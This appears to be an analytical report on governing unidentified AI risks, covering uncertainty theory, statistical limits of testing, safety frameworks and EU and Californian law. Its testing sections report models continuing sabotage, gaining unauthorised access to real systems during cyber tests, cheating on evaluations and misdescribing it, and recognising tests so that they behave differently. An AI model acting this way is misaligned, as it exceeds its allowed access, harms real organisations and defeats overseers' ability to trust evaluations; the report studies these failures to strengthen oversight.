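# Governing AI for risks nobody has identified: room for development and minimum safety limits

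## Risks nobody has identified, and the two aims of governing them

AI governance covers the laws, standards and institutions that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it relies on lists of known risks. Legislators name dangerous uses, developers test for named failures, and regulators check the results. But these lists include only risks that somebody has thought of, and companies release AI systems before anyone has seen everything they do. Some systems will therefore cause harms that nobody had listed when they were approved.

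A government that takes unidentified AI risks seriously has two aims. It wants to leave people free to try out a technology whose effects are still unclear, because much of its value will come from uses nobody has thought of yet. It also wants to maintain a minimum level of safety against dangers nobody predicted. Whether it can do both depends a good deal on what "unknown" means.

### Known risks, known unknowns and unknown unknowns

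Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the last two of these terms famous at a news briefing in 2002, although engineers had used them since the 1950s.

A known risk is a harm that people have described and whose likelihood and size they can measure. For example, a hospital that has run an image classifier on thousands of scans can count how often the classifier misses a tumour.

A known unknown is a harm that somebody has described but whose likelihood or size nobody knows. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026), on the OECD's AI policy blog, gives the example of cyberattacks. Advanced AI systems can help with certain cyber tasks, but nobody can estimate how much they will raise the frequency or severity of attacks across an economy.

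An unknown unknown is a possible harm that nobody has identified, so it has neither a description nor a probability. A harm leaves this category as soon as somebody describes it, so we can give only the sources of such harms, not examples. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models, quotes an earlier warning that users may find applications for a model, or ways of prompting it, that nobody anticipated before its release. A harm that arises from such a use was an unknown unknown when the model was released.

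Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophic events into those nobody has imagined, those imagined but yet to happen, and those already observed. Harms can move between these groups. Writing detailed scenarios moves events out of the unimagined group before they occur, though nobody can say how many remain in it.

A list can omit a real possibility for two different reasons, which *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty* (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016) illustrates with roulette. American wheels have a double zero as well as the single zero found on European wheels. A player at an American wheel who has only ever seen European ones never thinks of the double zero. Another player knows both kinds but wrongly believes that this wheel is European, and so has thought of the double zero and ruled it out. Europeans made the second mistake about black swans, which they thought impossible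 until a Dutch expedition found some in Western Australia in the late 17th century. A regulator can address the first mistake by trying to imagine more possible harms, and the second by re-examining the reasons for ruling a harm out.

In the same example, both players know that the next spin is an open question, but they lack one of the answers. Faulkner and colleagues reserve "unknown unknown" for the stricter case in which a person doesn't even know there is a question. The definition used here is wider and includes any harm that nobody has identified. A regulator can always ask what else a system might do, and can base decisions on the fact that it has no complete answer.

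The word "nobody" also excludes from the definition any harm that a developer has seen and the regulator has not. In that case the regulator needs disclosure rather than foresight. Disclosure has limits, though. White and Lidskog (2022) argue in *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence* that developers and researchers also find the risks of AI hard to comprehend.

### Risk and uncertainty

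These ideas rest on an older distinction from the American economist Frank Knight, whose *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) separated three ways of arriving at a probability. The chance of throwing a six follows from the shape of the die. The chance that a building burns down can't be worked out that way, but an insurer can group similar buildings and count the fires. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can use neither method, because the decision is so nearly unique that there are too few similar past cases to count. The manufacturer forms an estimate, and perhaps a second estimate of how far to trust the first.

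Knight called the measurable cases "risk" and the unmeasurable ones "uncertainty". In practice, they differ because risks become predictable when grouped. An insurer with thousands of policies, for example, turns unpredictable fires into a fairly steady annual cost. Knight did not think the distinction was sharp, since one can always form some loose class of comparable cases, and he held that even true uncertainties become a little more regular in groups.

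Carpenter and colleagues set out the standard insurance formula, which makes it easy to see where each kind of harm drops out:

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Here $N(t)$ is the number of harmful events up to time $t$, $Z_i$ is the loss from the $i$-th event, and $X(t)$ is the total loss. If events arrive at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year and the size of each loss does not depend on the number of events, the expected loss in a year is $\lambda$ times the average loss. Suppose an airline's booking assistant makes 40 costly mistakes a year, at an average of 500 euros each. The airline can budget for the expected loss of 20,000 euros. An analyst can use the same formula for AI-assisted cyberattacks, but has no reliable numbers to put into it. For an unknown unknown, nobody knows to apply the formula at all. An assessor who adds up only the listed harms in effect assumes that the expected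 loss from every unlisted harm is zero.

Unknown unknowns lie beyond Knight's uncertainty as people usually understand it, because the manufacturer in his example knows roughly what could go wrong. Knight did briefly allow for events nobody foresees when he added to his list of factors occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment. Carpenter and colleagues think the most advanced AI belongs in this category, and they compare it with medicine. A doctor who worries that a new drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and needs to learn only how often the drug causes it. Medicine took more than a century to build the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to count such harms.

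*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) argues that the word "risk" implies a probability and some degree of control over the future, so it does not fit AI harms for which both are missing. A law that tells companies to manage "risks" encourages them to focus on the ones they can already list.

### Sudden events and slow build-up

Unidentified harm can strike all at once or build up from many effects, each too small to count as an incident. Weng (2025), in *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*, a Chinese paper on minimum safety limits for AI, calls the first kind a "black swan" and the second a "grey rhino". A black swan is a sudden crisis that is hard to foresee. Weng's examples are a self-driving car that misreads a road sign and causes an accident, and a medical system that makes a fatal error whose logic nobody can trace. A grey rhino is a visible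 threat that grows step by step while people ignore it. For this kind, Weng cites social media algorithms that limit users to a narrow range of information, and racial bias in face recognition. Both showed early signs, but commercial interest and habits of thought made them seem acceptable.

The animal metaphors are useful for describing the shapes risks take, but less useful for classifying unknowns. A grey rhino is a risk in plain sight that people lack the will to act on, so it is not strictly an unknown. Weng also uses "black swan" more loosely than Nassim Taleb, who popularised the term in 2007 and required an event to lie outside regular expectations, have an extreme impact and look explainable afterwards. A car misreading a sign is by now a familiar worry with an uncertain frequency, which makes it a known unknown.

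It is therefore better to treat the shape of a harm separately from the state of knowledge about it. Neither animal covers a slow harm that nobody has noticed. Suppose a popular tutoring program slightly weakened some ability that no school tests. No single lesson would look like an accident, and no pupil would have anything to report. Unlike a sudden harm, which people can at least notice when it happens, a slow one may go undetected unless someone has been measuring the right thing for years.

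### Collingridge's dilemma

The problem with waiting for evidence, which seems the natural response to ignorance, is that the technology may be hard to change by the time the evidence arrives. David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described this "dilemma of control" in 1980. To avoid a technology's bad effects, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology, but they seldom have both the knowledge and the ability at the same time. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) reprints Collingridge's own short version, which begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow.

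People learn about a technology's effects late because those effects appear through use. By then the technology is harder to control, for more political reasons. People and institutions have adjusted their behaviour around it, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that groups with an interest in keeping it form around it and obstruct the controls that experience has shown to be desirable. This is happening quickly with AI. OECD figures cited by Régis and colleagues put the share of firms using AI at 8.7% in 2023 and 20.2% in 2025.

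The dilemma is most severe for slow harms, because evidence of them builds up during the same years that the technology becomes hard to remove.

Collingridge proposed ways to control technology without forecasting what will go wrong. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite his dilemma and neglect these remedies. He wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open so that they never depend on one, and to prefer technologies that tolerate error and that people can still correct. A system of many small units leaves more choices than one built from a few very large units on specialised infrastructure. Experience with similar decisions can also help people avoid big mistakes before they understand a particular technology.

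Rules can also become entrenched. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), a chartered engineer writing as prof serious warns that early constraints get built into technical infrastructure and shape everything designed afterwards. Repealing a rule may then be easier than undoing its technical effects.

### The two aims

Each half of the dilemma supports one of the two aims. A regulator who writes detailed rules at the start will probably write the wrong ones, because early knowledge is poor. This supports leaving *development space*, the freedom a regulator deliberately gives people to build and use a new technology while its effects are unclear. But control is weak later on, so a regulator who leaves everything open may be unable to change course. The second aim is therefore to set a *safety floor*, a minimum safety requirement that applies whatever the benefits of a system and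 whatever the cause of harm.

The clearest legal statement of the two aims is Article 55 of China's 2019 Regulations on Optimizing the Business Environment (*优化营商环境条例*), which took effect on 1 January 2020. The article is not specific to AI and covers all new technologies, industries, forms of business and business models. It tells governments and their departments to regulate these in an "inclusive and prudent" way, on the principle of encouraging innovation, and to write rules and standards for each category according to its nature. They must leave ample room for development while ensuring quality and safety. They may neither simply ban new things nor leave them unregulated.

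Under the article's last clause, officials cannot ban an activity just because they dislike uncertainty, or do nothing just because they like investment. Some regulators watch a new activity for a fixed period before they write detailed rules.

Article 55 gives no guidance for cases where the two aims conflict. It does not define the safety that authorities must ensure, or rank safety against room for development. Article 54 favours safety, requiring full inspection coverage in fields that directly affect public safety and people's lives and health, while ordinary businesses face only random checks. Article 39 favours development, because it forbids new licences wherever supervision during and after the activity can solve the problem. Article 69 lists ten specific failings for which officials can be held to account. All ten involve burdening firms or treating them badly, and none involves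 leaving a dangerous technology unregulated. An official reading the whole document would therefore have more reason to fear regulating too much than too little.

### Planning for what nobody can describe

An obvious objection to a safety floor for unidentified harms is that nobody can plan for what nobody can describe. In a careful recent version of this objection, prof serious argues that rules based on speculative harms fix a constraint before anyone understands the scale or mechanism of the harm. Such rules can also restrict the experiments that would reveal the danger, which prolongs the uncertainty used to justify them. The essay instead proposes an observatory with access to data, reports of incidents and near misses, and a direct route to bodies that can act quickly.

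This is a strong argument against rules aimed at one conjectured mechanism. But the observatory is also a preparation for harms that nobody has described, since somebody has to fund it, staff it and give it legal access to data before the first surprise. So the dispute is about which preparations make sense without a known cause. An institution can prepare for at least three things: kinds of consequence, speed and irreversibility.

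Harm can have countless causes, but many of them lead to the same few consequences, such as injury, financial loss or the failure of an essential service. Insurers already assess risks by their consequences to some extent. In 2024, the US government's terrorism insurance programme asked them to estimate the cost of an attack that has never happened, a car bomb in Atlanta that spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. It asked about property damage, interrupted business and injured workers inside a defined zone. Most of the answers would also apply if an accident had contaminated the same streets.

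*Converging Risks*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, uses a national security formula in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. People who cannot identify the threat can still work on reducing vulnerability and consequence. The formula slightly overstates how well this works, since a weakness that matters for one threat may be irrelevant to another. But backups and limits on how far a failure can spread help against many threats. Régis and colleagues report that a new guide for policymakers similarly recommends reducing vulnerabilities, limiting the spread of harm and preserving the capacity to adapt.

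The benefit of responding faster can be calculated without knowing what the fault is. Suppose a faulty system harms 1,000 people an hour. If the authorities need two days to notice, two to decide and one to get the system switched off, the fault harms 120,000 people. If they can do all of it in one day, it harms 24,000.

Watching for harm and reacting to it is not enough when the harm cannot be undone. Weng describes an automated car that identifies a pedestrian, calculates a path and brakes within a tenth of a second, so a sensor error leads directly to an irreversible physical movement. An observatory cannot react in that time, nor can it restore a permanent loss on a larger scale. Even without knowing why people might want to undo a deployment, a regulator can ask whether they could. If they could not, the protection has to be in place beforehand.

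These preparations offer less than foresight. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a paper that treats AI and society as one complex system, argues that governance should promise robustness and the capacity to respond to surprises, not certainty or control. But planning by consequence still depends on the damage being of a kind that people already recognise. None of these defences would stop a loss that nobody yet thinks of as a loss, and if it came slowly, it might continue unchecked for a long time.

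## Estimating how much testing has missed

Testers cannot list the failures that a test has missed, but two simple statistical formulas can sometimes help them estimate how common those failures could be. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of a system that has passed every trial. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next failure will be of a type nobody has seen before. Both formulas depend on assumptions that often don't hold for AI systems.

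### What a clean record proves

Suppose researchers test a model a hundred times to show that it cannot lie. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from a European think tank, points out that a single lie would prove that it can. If they find none, they have shown only that the model did not lie in those hundred tests.

A clean record still contains some information. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent, it passes $n$ trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. A high failure rate makes a long clean run very unlikely. Setting the probability of the run to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a result:

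$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For the hundred tests for lying, the limit is 3%. 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would pass all $n$ trials less than one time in twenty.

Even a low limit on the failure rate can mean a lot of harm when a system has many users. After 10,000 clean trials, a system may still fail as often as 3 times in every 10,000 uses. If people use it 5 million times a day, that would mean 1,500 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but 10,000 trials are too few to show this. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, a developer would need 15 million clean trials.

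The limit also covers only failures that the testers would recognise. If the people grading a medical chatbot check only whether it recommends the right dose, they will pass an answer that gives the right dose and also persuades the patient to skip a scan. The rule of three therefore works for harms that nobody has identified only if the harm would be obvious to anyone who saw it happen.

### The chance that the next failure is new

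CFG compares people who test AI models to children on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't count the remaining eggs, but it does give the chance that the next one found will be of a new kind. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking during the war. If $N$ is the number of reports so far and $N_1$ is the number of reports whose type has appeared exactly once, then

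$$P(\text{next report shows a new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

This is because the next report to arrive is in much the same position as one taken out of the file. A report taken out would be new to someone who had read only the others if it is the only one of its type, which is true of a fraction $N_1/N$ of the reports.

Suppose a regulator holds 2,000 reports of failures in a chatbot, and 60 of them each describe a type of failure found in no other report. The chance that the next report describes a new type is about 60/2,000, or 3%.

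Together, the two formulas give a rough minimum for the number of types of failure that testing has missed. By the rule of three, a type that has not appeared in 2,000 reports probably accounts for less than 0.15% of reports. The missing 3% is therefore probably spread over at least twenty or so types, and could be spread over thousands.

The estimate also depends on how the analyst sorts the reports. Sorting wrong-dose reports by drug will produce many more categories with only one report than putting them all under "wrong dose". A regulator who wants to compare this year's figure with last year's therefore has to keep the categories fixed. The method also needs a collection of reports, which usually requires somebody to have a duty to report.

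### Where both estimates fail

Both formulas assume that future uses resemble past trials. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, explain why engineers can't assume this for a system like an automatic emergency brake. The brake works in an "open context", an environment that nobody can specify completely, and the environment can change after the design is finished. A million kilometres without a failure on German motorways would give a very low limit, but only for German motorways.

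The change in conditions that makes a model behave differently can be quite small. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for models that sabotage the research they are asked to help with. It found no case of a model starting to do so unprompted. In a second set of tests, the models had to continue work in which sabotage was already under way. Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, two other Anthropic models did so 3% and 4% of the time, and a fourth model never did. No number of trials in the first set of tests would have been enough to calculate the 7% rate in the second.

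Adversaries cause a different problem because they look for failures on purpose. If one prompt in ten million defeats a safeguard, a tester who tries 10,000 random prompts has a one in a thousand chance of finding it. An attacker who finds it can reuse it and share it with others, so the safeguard's failure rate for that attacker is close to 100%. CFG describes a harmless example in which two researchers discovered that ChatGPT gave absurd answers when they asked it to repeat certain strings. For "SolidGoldMagikarp", which few ordinary users would ever have typed, it defined the word "distribute".

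The formulas are weakest for catastrophes that can happen only once. A system that has run for 1,000 days without a catastrophe could, by the rule of three, still have a 0.3% chance of one each day. That adds up to a two in three chance over the following year. Bringing the yearly chance below 1% by this method would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. The Good–Turing estimate is no better, since it counts a report of a death the same as a report of a misspelt name. A clean record will never be long enough, so a regulator needs other reasons to think that such a catastrophe can't happen or that something would stop it.

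### How few tests look for unlisted risks

Testers can reduce these gaps by searching for failures that are not on their lists. To check how often they do, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They classified each benchmark by whether people are aware of the risk it tests and whether they understand that risk.

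They found that 170 of the benchmarks test for well-known risks, often with fixed prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of a familiar problem, for instance by automatically varying the prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Five deal with weaknesses that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety testers tend to ignore, such as the drop in performance when new data differ from the training data. Only two address unknown unknowns. One uses language models to write large numbers of new test questions, and the other involves observing several models as they interact.

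The figure of two out of 210 probably overstates the neglect. A benchmark has to stay fixed so that people can compare scores, which makes it poorly suited to open-ended search. Red-teaming, in which people try by any means to make a system misbehave, is better suited, but the review counted it only when it formed part of a benchmark. Still, developers often present benchmark scores as evidence of safety, and the scores are weak evidence even for the risks they cover. For 166 of the benchmarks, the main or only result is a share of passes and failures, and confidence intervals are usually missing. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm.

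Pass rates can also mislead because they ignore how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. But users ask for sexual content over a hundred times as often. By the formula, about 1 query in 100,000 gets past the model in the first category and about 900 in the second. (The paper's table gives about 120 for the second, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.)

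Company policies show the same gap. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve developers published safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated these frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. One or two researchers gave the first scores and two more reviewed them. The overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

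No company scored above 10% on finding previously unknown risks, which is the score for merely acknowledging the issue. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks". The other nine companies made no such acknowledgement. Most of the frameworks cover two to four named dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and none sets out a process for adding others.

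These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and a company may do more than it promises. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 publication but received no credit for it, because the raters considered only the frameworks. The raters also had a stake in one result, since their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework.

The frameworks have changed since. Anthropic's 34% describes an old text, because the company issued a new version in February 2026, after the rating had closed, and has revised it again since then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, and new rules for risk reports, but no process for finding new kinds of risk. Revisions can also loosen a framework. A draft from xAI contained specific capability thresholds, which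 the company removed from the final version in August 2025.

### The test incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases from that year in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the open internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

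Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four cases. Staff found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, when they were collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator and noticed a set that the scan had missed. A confidence interval calculated from the first scan would not have allowed for this, because the missing transcripts were never in the sample. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first filter had flagged, and found the same four cases and no others as serious. At that scale, the result depends far less on sample size than on how well the filter and Claude recognise incidents.

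AISI also had an incident in July, in a test that deliberately gave AI agents internet access to make a hacking exercise realistic. Some of the agents targeted real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs. The activity continued from 25 to 28 July, when AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Most of it came from Claude Mythos 5, which took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which states that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no real-world harm.

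AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls this one of several such incidents across the sector. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet controls and begun monitoring runs in real time. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training.

People had worried for years about AI systems acting outside a test environment, so the incidents were not strictly unknown unknowns. The testers knew this harm was possible but missed how it could happen. In Anthropic's four cases, the cause was an ordinary mistake in setting up a network. A correct list of risks can still fail to protect anybody if testers assume that the test environment is securely isolated.

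Tests can also miss behaviour because they happen too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. It argues that such testing could not have caught an OpenAI incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which sells evaluation and monitoring services, wants outside testers to have the same access as employees.

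Models also break the rules of tests in less dramatic ways. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating on cyber tests sometimes attempted it, for example by searching the internet for the solution. When the testers asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, which is an error on the cautious side for a regulator but still makes the test result unreliable.

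### Models that suspect a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests, and for years regulators learned very little from the clean results about the cars' emissions on the road. Advanced AI models can now often recognise a test without being programmed to, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes two ways a model may respond. It may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, or it may behave more cooperatively than it otherwise would.

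AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 trials on a model like this and sees no failures. If the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, only the 400 trials in which it had no such suspicion are evidence about ordinary use. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 400, which is 25 times higher. At 5 million uses a day, the new limit corresponds to 37,500 failures a day.

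This calculation may exclude too many trials. A model can consider that it is in a test and still do what it would have done anyway, in which case all 10,000 trials count. A clean record doesn't show whether suspicion changed the model's behaviour. The calculation may also include too many trials, because the model gave no sign of suspicion in the 400 but may still have been suspicious in some of them. A forum post titled *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Mythos has behaved as if it recognised a test without any trace of this in its written reasoning.

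Testers rely on that written reasoning to find out what a model has noticed, but it is becoming less informative. AISI found that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Other oversight methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

Models' awareness of being tested has already limited what outside evaluators can conclude. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo Research gave it as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. One response is to make tests more realistic, and AISI has built a tool that imitates the environments in which companies use these models. This may work for a while, but it becomes harder as models get better at spotting small inconsistencies.

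Mistaking a real situation for a test is also dangerous. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models treated real systems as part of a simulation. A model that has learned to expect tests may be careless when its actions have real consequences, so suspicion of being tested does not necessarily make a model look safer than it is.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic argues unusually directly about problems its tests may have missed. One of the report's main claims is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic gives four arguments for the claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, how the current models were trained, and the company's alignment tests. Each supports only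 the weaker conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Four moderately reassuring arguments can together make a strong case if each could fail only for a separate reason. But evaluation awareness could undermine at least two of them at once, because the good record of earlier models also rests partly on tests. The report lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

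METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, published an outside assessment of this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They also doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

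That last doubt matters most for unidentified harm. If a method would produce the same reassuring result whether the risk was low or high, that result is hardly evidence. A judgement that relies on a model's limited capability has to be made again for each stronger model.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. Reviewers who work only from a company's report can find weak reasoning, but they have little chance of finding a failure that the company's staff overlooked.

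METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the risks of using AI to speed up AI research. METR had much more access for this review, published in November, and drew on extensive internal data. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

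## Writing legal duties that reach unlisted risks

The wording of a company's legal duties determines whether anyone has to look for the failures that tests miss. Most AI statutes cover only risks that a company knows about or could reasonably have foreseen. Lawyers have good reasons for this *foreseeability limit*, but it leaves nobody responsible for preventing a harm that nobody could have predicted. Legislators can draft broader duties, though these are somewhat less clear.

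### The foreseeability limit

The EU's AI Act places extra duties concerning "systemic risk" on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a risk that is specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The effect on the market must come either from the models' reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to society at large or to people's health, safety, security or basic rights.

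Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, object that this definition largely ignores the unpredictable, cascading risks of connected systems. The criticism is slightly too strong, because they don't mention that a risk can also qualify through a model's reach, whether or not it was foreseeable. But knowing that many people use a model doesn't tell a company which harm to prevent. The Act also defines "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and nobody can estimate either for a harm that nobody has identified.

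Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, have other duties. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires them to manage risks throughout a system's life. They must identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of using the system as intended, and estimate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Once the system is in use, they must evaluate other risks that show up in monitoring data. They must then adopt measures to reduce risk, but the clause on measures refers only to the known and reasonably foreseeable risks.

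Under a strict reading of this, a provider that discovered a new risk through monitoring would have no duty to act on it. A court would probably avoid that result, because a risk becomes known as soon as the provider discovers it, and Article 9 requires providers to repeat the process regularly. That still leaves a gap before the risk is discovered. Providers must also test their systems against metrics chosen beforehand, but nobody can choose a metric for a harm they haven't thought of.

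California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a similar limit. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that one of the most advanced models will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the listed behaviours: the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A foreseeable harm can therefore fall outside the definition because it involves none of these behaviours or because it builds up over many incidents.

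Legislators accept the foreseeability limit because nobody could obey a duty to prevent harm they couldn't predict, and because almost any accident looks predictable afterwards. A risk is "reasonably foreseeable" if a reasonable developer would have predicted it, so a company that never thought about the risk can still be at fault.

The company's liability depends heavily on how precisely it had to foresee the harm. In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, where sparks from welding set it alight and the fire damaged a wharf. The Privy Council decided that the ship's charterers did not have to pay for the fire, because they could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole that workmen had left unattended, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed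 his claim because anyone could predict that a child might get burned by a paraffin lamp, even though nobody could have predicted the explosion. A legislator who describes harms by their consequences therefore makes more harms with unexpected causes count as foreseeable.

### Lists, open categories and duties of care

To compare the drafting options, suppose that thousands of pharmacies order their stock through AI assistants built on the same general-purpose model. One morning, the assistants all read about a fire at a factory that makes a heart drug, and each sensibly orders three months' supply. Wholesalers run out within hours, and 60 patients die before deliveries resume. No assistant has malfunctioned and nobody has attacked anything. Nobody had thought of this harm when the developer released the model.

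The simplest option is a closed list of banned uses or regulated risks. Companies can see what the list covers, and a court only has to decide whether the conduct fits the description. The AI Act's bans work this way. One forbids inferring people's emotions at work or school. A post from AEI, an American think tank, points out that such bans apply regardless of what an assessment of the trade-offs would show.

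A closed list can leave out even a well-known harm for years. Apps that digitally undress people in photographs appeared in 2019, but the AI Act that legislators adopted in 2024 did not ban them. An amending regulation that came into force in July 2026 did. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the changes, the amendment increased the number of banned practices from eight to ten and gave companies until 2 December to comply with the new bans. The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months.

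Companies can also design around a list. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* warns that they may split a regulated system into parts, or rebrand it, without making it much safer. Kaminski's 2023 law review article, *Regulating the Risks of AI*, found a related fault in the draft AI Act, whose tiers were so sharply bounded that a system just outside them would escape regulation entirely.

The drug shortage falls outside all these lists. The AI Act neither bans software that orders a pharmacy's stock nor treats it as high-risk. Sixty deaths meet SB 53's threshold, but the model did none of the things on California's list. If the law consisted only of closed lists, nobody would have had a duty to prevent the shortage.

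Legislators can add an open category to a list of risks. Companies still get clear rules for the named risks, and a regulator can act on others without waiting for a new law. Kolt and colleagues favour open wording because no set of detailed rules can anticipate every contingency. *Recital 110*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, uses open wording for systemic risks, which "include, but are not limited to" effects such as major accidents and serious consequences for public health. However, most of the listed effects must be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", which again excludes unforeseeable effects that have not yet occurred.

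The drug shortage had serious consequences for public health, so it fits Recital 110's description. But a regulator would have to show that the harm belonged in the category before it could criticise anything the developer did, and the developer would reply that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Courts often make this harder by reading general words at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the named ones. Companies also tend to focus on the named risks, as most of their published safety frameworks show.

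A general duty of care can cover risks that the law does not list. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, for example, requires employers to avoid exposing the public to risks to health or safety, so far as is reasonably practicable. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not practicably have done more. The duty also covers technologies that did not exist in 1974.

A company under a general duty may learn what the duty required only after something has gone wrong. A court compares the company's conduct with that of a reasonable company, usually with the help of experts who describe normal practice. A new field may have no normal practice, or every company in it may have overlooked the same danger. English courts also consider foreseeability when they decide what was practicable.

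After the drug shortage, a prosecutor could use the reasoning in *Hughes* to argue that software for ordering medicine carries an obvious danger that patients will go without their medicine. This argument is fairly strong against the company that built the ordering assistant, but much weaker against the developer of the underlying model, who may not have known that pharmacies were using the model.

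### The duty to search in the EU Code of Practice

Legislators can also require companies to look for new risks and keep a record of the search. Companies can meet this duty even though nobody can promise to prevent an unknown harm, and a regulator can check their work before anyone is hurt.

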